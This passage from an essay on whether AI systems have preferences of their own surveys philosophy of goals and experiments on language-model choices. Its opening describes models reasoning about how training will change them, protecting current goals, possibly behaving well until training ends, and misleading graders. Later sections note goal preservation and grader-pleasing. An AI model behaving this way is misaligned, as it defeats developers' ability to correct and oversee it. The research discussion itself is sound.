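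Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the model foresees how it may change and judges the change by its current values. In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seems to believe that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers want. They warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well until training ended, and then pursue those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning.

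If that guess is right, the reasoning needn't come from a stable final goal. It might have begun as a way of earning reward and spread to situations where it earned none. Models other than GLM-5.3 apparently reason about their successors too. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions evidence that models sometimes take the effect on later checkpoints into account when they act, and that some describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

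Even a goal that developers approve of could lead a model to mislead them. Suppose a model values honesty and believes one answer is right, but expects its grader to reward another. It might reason that a low score for the honest answer would make it less honest, and so give the answer it thinks is wrong.

Its developers would find this hard to detect. A model whose only goal was a high score would give the same answer, and a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its choice.

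## When a preference counts as the machine's own

A model that gives its grader the expected answer may be trying to preserve its honesty or only to get a high score. Observers who disagree about which goal it has may also disagree about what it means to have a goal. "The machine prefers this" can mean at least four things, and in some of these senses even a thermostat has preferences.

### Four senses of "preference"

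In the weakest sense, a system has a goal if describing it that way helps somebody predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. According to Andy Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton applied Dennett's idea in a 2016 post to McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which mentions goals but gives no way to tell whether something has one. Sutton proposed that a system seeks a goal if people understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20°C, while a technician repairing it does best to think about its parts. Both can be right, because on this view the goal lies in the relation between the thermostat and the observer.

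Levine thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But he also shows that the stance fails for the thermostat if somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then responds to a cold room by making it colder, so the resident's description worked only while the wiring stayed the same.

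A stricter sense requires the agent's choices to be consistent. They should be transitive and stay the same regardless of the wording or order of the options. The thermostat passes this test easily because, with its normal wiring, it always brings the room closer to 20°C.

An even stricter definition treats a preference as a state inside the system that represents an outcome and drives the system towards it. The thermostat's dial setting is a minimal case, since it represents a temperature and changing it changes what the heater does. But the thermostat can't use that setting to find another way of warming the room, whereas a person who wants to be warm can light a fire, shut the window or put on a coat.

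The most demanding sense comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two addicts who crave a drug. One hates the craving and struggles against it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that when the unwilling addict gives in, the force that moves him is in a sense not his own. On this view, a desire is the agent's own if the agent wants to be moved by it. The thermostat's setting does not meet this standard, because the thermostat has no attitude to it.

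Whether a machine's preferences could be "more than its given objective" depends on which sense of "preference" is meant. Attributing a preference to the machine is too weak a test, because an observer can often describe the same behaviour as pursuing the designers' goal or some other one. Predictions of what a machine will do in a new place depend on its inner state, or at least on a pattern of choices that extends beyond training. The lamp-seeking robot has a goal that its makers never specified, and it will go to the wrong bay whether or not it endorses that goal.

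Whether a preference belongs to the machine depends partly on whether the machine endorses it. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor may embrace medicine on reflection or reject it, so the origin of a desire doesn't settle whose it is. Similarly, a machine might fully endorse the objective its makers gave it, and its preference would then be its own even though it adds nothing to that objective. The lamp-seeker's preference does go beyond the objective it was given, but it isn't the machine's own.

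Training also produced whatever standards the machine uses to reflect, as a sceptic will point out, but upbringing and evolution did the same for people. Frankfurt's critics have long asked why a desire about desires should count as the person's own any more than a craving does, and that question is no easier to answer for humans than for machines.

### Wheeler on self-generated goals

In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler asks what a machine would need to generate its own goals that diverge radically from ours. He starts from three aspects of control that Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, considered important for autonomy. An agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose from within rather than from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them.

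Wheeler describes a simulation of birds to show how order can arise from within a system. Each bird follows three rules about its distance from its neighbours and its speed, and together they form a flock that can steer round obstacles, though no rule mentions a flock. He adds that self-organisation can't be enough for autonomy, because slime moulds and some chemical reactions organise themselves too.

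Language models rank high on Boden's scale in some respects and low in others. Training shapes nearly everything they do, but all copies of a model share the same training, whereas Boden was interested in how different experiences make individuals different. Copies differ mainly in their instructions, conversations and stored memories. Models can comment at length on their own tendencies but can seldom change them directly.

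Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires the agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. He admits that this raises hard questions about what makes a plan the agent's own and whether the agent must be conscious, so he turns to the easier question of whether a machine could add new desires, values and beliefs to the set that governs its behaviour. Some researchers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities on new evidence, and AI programs have long used that method.

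This explains belief better than desire. Evidence can show that a job is dull, but that counts against the job only if the agent already cares about dullness. A machine could treat "this is worth pursuing" as a hypothesis and update its probability, but it would need a standard for what counts as evidence. Petersen's machine, which was unsure of its own utility function, also lacked such a standard.

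Wheeler also starts from the intuition that only a fully autonomous machine would pose the threat he describes. That seems too reassuring, because Iron Ore AI never revises its life-plan but still ends up planning to remove people's homes.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Evidence of a preference, in any sense of the word, usually starts with behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to find the reward function that an optimally behaving agent is maximising. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that one of them is zero everywhere. If nothing earns any reward, every policy is equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal. A robot that takes forty parcels to bay 3 might be maximising deliveries, scans or visits to bay 3, or it might have no reward to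 maximise.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that best distinguishes the observed policy from other policies, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity if the agent's choices contain a known kind of randomness. Breaking the scanner at bay 3 is a simple example of changing the environment, because a robot whose goal is deliveries would then act differently from one whose goal is scans.

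These remedies assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its errors follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

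The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The robot that delivers to bay 3 fits all these descriptions:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Parcels delivered to bay 3 | Well |
| Parcels kept away from bay 3 | As badly as possible, always choosing what serves its goal worst |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine whatever its goal is |
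| To do exactly what it does at each moment | It takes whichever action pays most immediately |

The obvious reply is that the first description is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter did, and found that it doesn't favour the sensible description. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

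so an agent that wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way behaves identically. Two minus signs add very little to a program. The descriptions in the last two rows are also short, because they just restate the behaviour.

By contrast, a sensible account of what a person wants has to identify which of their actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to include such details, which would make it longer.

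Further observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Simplicity depends on the choice of computer language, just as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the reference machine, but the result holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who guess each other's wishes must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. People assume, for example, that someone who drops a plate didn't want to break it, but such assumptions may not apply to a machine.

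An agent's beliefs cause a similar difficulty. Levine describes an agent that chooses between treatment A, which works only when a hidden factor is present, and treatment B, which works only when it is absent. Experimenters vary the probability of the factor and see that the agent switches from B to A at 25%. At that point the two treatments must have the same expected value to the agent, so 0.25 × (value of A) = 0.75 × (value of B), where each value is what the treatment is worth in the cases it suits. A's value is therefore three times B's. If the agent cares only about the number of cures, it must believe that A cures three times as often in the cases it suits. But it might instead think both treatments equally effective and care three times as much about patients with the factor. Observers can use such experiments to work out an agent's beliefs if they already know its goal, but they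 can't work out both from behaviour alone.

All the descriptions in the table predict the same behaviour, so choosing between them would not improve the predictions of someone who already knew everything the robot would do. The choice matters to anyone who has seen only part of its behaviour or wants to know whether the robot is getting what it wants. By looking inside a machine, engineers can also get evidence that its behaviour doesn't provide, but they still need to decide which internal state counts as the goal.

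### Choices without consequences

Most tests of language models look for consistent choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

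To turn the choices into utilities, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for wavering. The probability that a model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences are.

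Coherence rose with the models' general ability. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. That fits the theory of goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show current models actively resisting change.

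Some of the inferred values were alarming. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this by fitting curves to many separate comparisons. If asked directly, the model might deny having such a preference, so its statements about its values can differ from its pattern of choices, much as they did for the cocaine users who denied preferring either button.

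These answers are still about imaginary worlds, and they had no consequences for the model. They may also depend on how researchers ask. A model that always answers "A" looks indifferent when researchers average its answers over both orders of the options, although those answers had nothing to do with the outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell warned that the format of a question strongly affects what such studies measure. Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore tests for stable preference, using conditions a model may fail. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options should give each label half of the probability, and its answer should be one of the options offered.

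### Choices with consequences

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did. They repeatedly asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly named topics such as consciousness and understanding. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model.

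After a tour, the model could move freely between the rooms. In some sessions, once it had read four letters, the favourite room began to cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room 2. In others, the criticism room paid 20 coins and the favourite room paid 2. Each model went through ten sessions under each arrangement, for a total of 90. The table gives the average number of letters read in the favourite room and the criticism room.

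| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs ten times more | Criticism room pays ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | No clear favourite | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 stayed with its stated interests under every arrangement, though only narrowly when criticism earned more coins. Sonnet 4 gave up its stated interests for coins, and Sonnet 3.7 hardly showed any. The models' responses to the coins are hard to interpret because nobody told them what the coins were for. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also handled the arithmetic badly, and Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

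In another experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, with items on autonomy and purpose in life. They repeated it with irrelevant changes, such as telling the model to put a flower emoji after every word. The answers shifted, though not at random. A person's sense of purpose wouldn't normally depend on emojis, so the shift is a reason to give the questionnaire less weight than the choices of room.

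The broadest test so far is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20 models from ten companies, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken these. Each model had to choose a task and then start doing it. In one experiment, it chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many, with pairs ranging from 5 or 10 to 80 or 160. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, most models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

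In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues scored the questions on the scale used to rate chess players, where models would choose a question with a 600-point lead about 97% of the time. The gap between a model's most and least popular kinds of question was typically more than 600 points. Questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome scored an average of 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so models would choose such a question over a similar one only about 14% of the time. Models also disliked real estate tasks, and Wang and colleagues could find no obvious cause for this in training.

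Nearly every model most preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. The researchers made these by letting models write freely and then composing questions that such writing would answer. A model writing freely produces the text that comes most readily to it, and it may choose leisure questions because they call for such text. Its preference therefore need not indicate the enjoyment that the name suggests.

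More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices. The correlation between ability and cycles was −0.67 for the questions, and −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured the option in one position. For tasks from different occupations, it weakened to −0.25 without those models, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that coherence grows with ability is decent for the questions but much weaker for the occupational tasks.

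Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies want models that will do tedious work, so an aversion to it seems unintended. But the researchers had no access to models from before their later training, so they can't tell whether the aversion came from human text, in which people often complain about tedium, or from something later. In either case, these models choose consistently between things that no designer is known to have ranked for them.

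A model might also choose what it thinks the testers want, as o3 did with its grader. Wang and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious which answer would please anyone. This reply is fairly convincing for real estate, but less so for the choice between a dull task and a clever one.

### Characters and preferences

Many researchers doubt that such choices reveal the model's own preferences. They think the model is only playing a character, by default the helpful assistant whose personality its developers have described. If it is told to play a villain, it makes a villain's choices. On this view, the preferences belong to the character, as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor.

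Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when it plays different characters. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used their choices to give each task a utility. They looked for a direction in each model's internal activity, meaning a pattern across its many numbers, that predicted these utilities. On tasks that weren't used to find the pattern, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

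In Gemma the pattern also influenced choices. The researchers could shift the probability that the model chose the first of two tasks between about 1% and about 99% by strengthening the pattern on one task's words and weakening it on the other's. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. So Gemma has something like an inner state that represents how good an option is and helps cause its choice.

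Next, the researchers told the model to play an evil character. Harmless tasks had scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on the pattern's scale under the default assistant, but under the evil character harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. Scores from a program that used only the content of the text didn't reverse in this way. The pattern also changed the choices of every character the researchers tried, and on open-ended questions it could make the evil character more evil.

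The characters therefore seem to share some machinery for valuing things but to have different values. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that remained whichever character was speaking. Some should have remained if a language model were, as some people picture it, a single hidden agent playing all the characters.

Manipulating the pattern had no comparable effect in Qwen, the larger model. When Qwen was trained to be a sadist, rather than just instructed to be one, the pattern found in the assistant was essentially no help in predicting the sadist's choices. Characters may be more separate in larger models, or the method may not suit Qwen's design.

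The role-play reading explains the reversal better than the idea of one fixed set of preferences does, but it doesn't make the preferences unreal or harmless. A model playing a dishonest agent with access to a bank account can actually move the money. The default character's preferences are the ones that matter for predicting a deployed agent, as long as that character stays in place. They are preferences in the sense of consistent choices and, at least in Gemma, in the sense of an inner state. Whether they count as its own may have a different answer for the network than for the character.

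Combining these designs could help separate the two readings. Researchers could tell models to play a clerk who loves alphabetizing words, then offer the clerk short and long lists. If the aversion to tedium disappeared, it belonged to the assistant role. If it remained, the model might still be playing the part badly, so the researchers should also ask it to predict what the clerk would choose. A model that correctly predicted the long list but kept choosing the short one, across many characters who enjoy such work, would be showing a preference that didn't come from its role.

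Endorsement is harder to test, because models are trained on many accounts of people examining their own desires and can easily write another. In one session of the building experiment, Opus 4 noticed that it was revisiting rooms to collect coins and wrote, "I need to resist the temptation". It forbade itself to visit more rooms and spent most of the rest of the session in the hallway. This looks a lot like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but also like a scene from a story. In another session, the same model kept collecting coins and gave a noble reason for it. Sonnet 4 sometimes announced that it would change rooms and then stayed where it was.

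Better evidence would come from giving a model lasting control over one of its tendencies, for example by letting it choose data for its further training. If the model had disowned that tendency and consistently used its control to weaken it, in different roles and without anyone suggesting it, its reflection would be affecting what it wanted.
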